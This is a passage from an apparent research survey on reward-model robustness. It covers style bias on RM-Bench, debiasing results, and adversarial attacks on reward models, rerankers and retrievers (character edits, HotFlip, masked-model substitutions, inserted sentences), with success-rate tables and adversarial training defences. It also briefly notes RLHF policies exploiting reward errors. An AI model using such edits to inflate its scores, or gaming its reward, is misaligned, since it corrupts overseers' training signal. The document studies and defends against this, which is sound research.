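| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
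| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters, more data (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary weights (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, new weights (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

The new weights raised accuracy on Hard by 14.2 points and lowered it on Easy by 14.0. On Normal, where style does not indicate the right answer, accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The model therefore relied less on style but was no better at finding errors. Its earlier score on Easy had overstated that ability, because a preference for elaborate responses happened to give the right answer there. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing debiasing methods also raised accuracy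 on Hard and lowered it on Easy.

With a more detailed target, which treated subjects separately, Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on Hard by 10.2 points but lowered it on Easy by 5.6. They had used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so results on a separate test matter. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 4.3 points with the detailed target, compared with 1.4 with the simpler one.

SOLAR shows the opposite preference, since it did better when the right response was plainer. A high Hard score alone therefore doesn't show that a model is unaffected by style.

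### One framework for attacks on scoring models

Search engines use scoring models too. A *dense retriever* turns a query and a passage into separate lists of numbers and compares them, while a *reranker* reads the two together and sorts the passages a retriever has found. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) study attacks on retrievers, rerankers and reward models. In all three, the basic failure is that an edit makes an irrelevant or rejected text score higher than a relevant or chosen one.

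This definition doesn't require people to label every edited text, so it takes much less work to apply than the checks on attacks against ordinary classifiers. It assumes that an edit never turns a rejected response into the better one. This assumption is safe for random misspellings but less so for word replacements. For example, changing "entanglement" back to "superposition" in the answer about the cat would correct the error, so the response would deserve its higher reward.

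Tamber and colleagues used four main attacks. The first makes simple changes to letters and words. The second uses HotFlip's gradient estimates to replace pieces of text. The third takes replacements from a masked language model. The fourth inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score rises at all.

They also compared several training methods. For simple edits, HotFlip replacements and inserted sentences, they generated an edited text y′ for each training text y and added a penalty proportional to

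max(0, R(x, y′) − R(x, y))²

The penalty applies only when the edit raises the score, so the model can still lower the reward for a response that an edit has damaged. The similarity term in *reWordBench*, by contrast, penalises changes in both directions. Another method, PGD, shifts the model's internal representation of the input slightly in the direction that most increases its error, much as attacks on images do. Tamber and colleagues also tried paraphrase training, and a combination of all the other methods.

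The table shows attack success rates against reward models built on Llama 3.2 3B, so lower is better. The first three attacks edited 300 rejected responses to 100 prompts that every model had ranked correctly beforehand.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip replacements | Masked-model replacements | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
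| HotFlip replacements | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combination | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against one kind of attack gave partial robustness to others. Training on HotFlip replacements also made simple edits less successful, but no method brought the success rate of masked-model replacements below 96%. Because the search allowed up to 512 rounds of edits, the number of rounds an attack needs is more informative than whether it succeeds. For masked-model replacements, the average number of rounds needed rose from 48.6 with ordinary training to 83.1 with the combination.

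Transfer was less reliable for rerankers. Training them on simple edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%, and training them on inserted sentences raised the success rate of simple edits from 94.2% to 96.2%. A developer who tested only the attack used in training would have missed both increases.

Paraphrase training helped least, although in Wu and colleagues' experiments its benefits had carried over to many other edits. The most likely reason is that *reWordBench* applies a fixed edit, while these attacks keep searching until they find one that works. The two experiments also used different training data and base models.

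The combined training barely changed ordinary accuracy, which averaged 63.3% on two benchmarks before and 62.9% after. It also seems to have helped in RLHF. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary reward model and with a robust one, then asked Gemini 3 Flash to compare the two models' responses. With medium-strength robust training, the judge preferred the robust version 46.3% to 42.6% under one setting and 46.1% to 39.9% under another, with the rest ties. These differences are small but statistically significant. Language models trained with the robust reward models also tended to drift less from their starting point, which fits the idea that they exploited fewer errors in the reward. No people compared the responses, so a preference that the judge shares with the reward models could have affected the result.

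### Both tests on the same model

No published study appears to run both a search-based attack and an expert-written contrast set on the same reward models. RM-Bench comes closest, because its Normal comparisons test whether a model misses errors and its Hard ones add a change of style. But the styles are fixed in advance, so it does not measure what a search could find. Separate papers have tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 in both ways. It scored 71.9% on Normal and 42.1% on Hard in RM-Bench. Wu and colleagues show one example in which changing a few words without changing the meaning reversed its preference, which is too little evidence to compare the two weaknesses.

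Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained reward models for both goals. A language model rewrote responses to make them better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learned to prefer the better version. To discourage reliance on style, they also put pairs of responses under an unrelated question and labelled each pair a tie, since neither response answers it.

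With Gemma 2 9B, this method beat its rivals on 21 of 23 edits in a reconstruction of *reWordBench*. Adding ties also worked better than training on the rewrites alone. On Chat Hard, the method beat RRM, an earlier approach to robust training, in only three of six settings. The experiments did not include a contrast set, so they don't directly measure how well the models detect small errors.

Work on judges has gone further towards combining the tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the grading rules, which should reverse the judge's decision. It also reformats, paraphrases, lengthens or shortens responses while preserving their quality, which should leave the grade unchanged. *MAWILE* (2026) edits the judge's instructions as well as the responses, and specifies for each type of edit whether and how the verdict should change.

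*BabelJudge* (2026) uses five edits that make a response worse, including cutting off the end, corrupting numbers and repeating sentences. Of the five, only repetition makes the response longer. A judge may miss a corrupted number because it didn't check it, but if it prefers the repetitive version, it is rewarding length.
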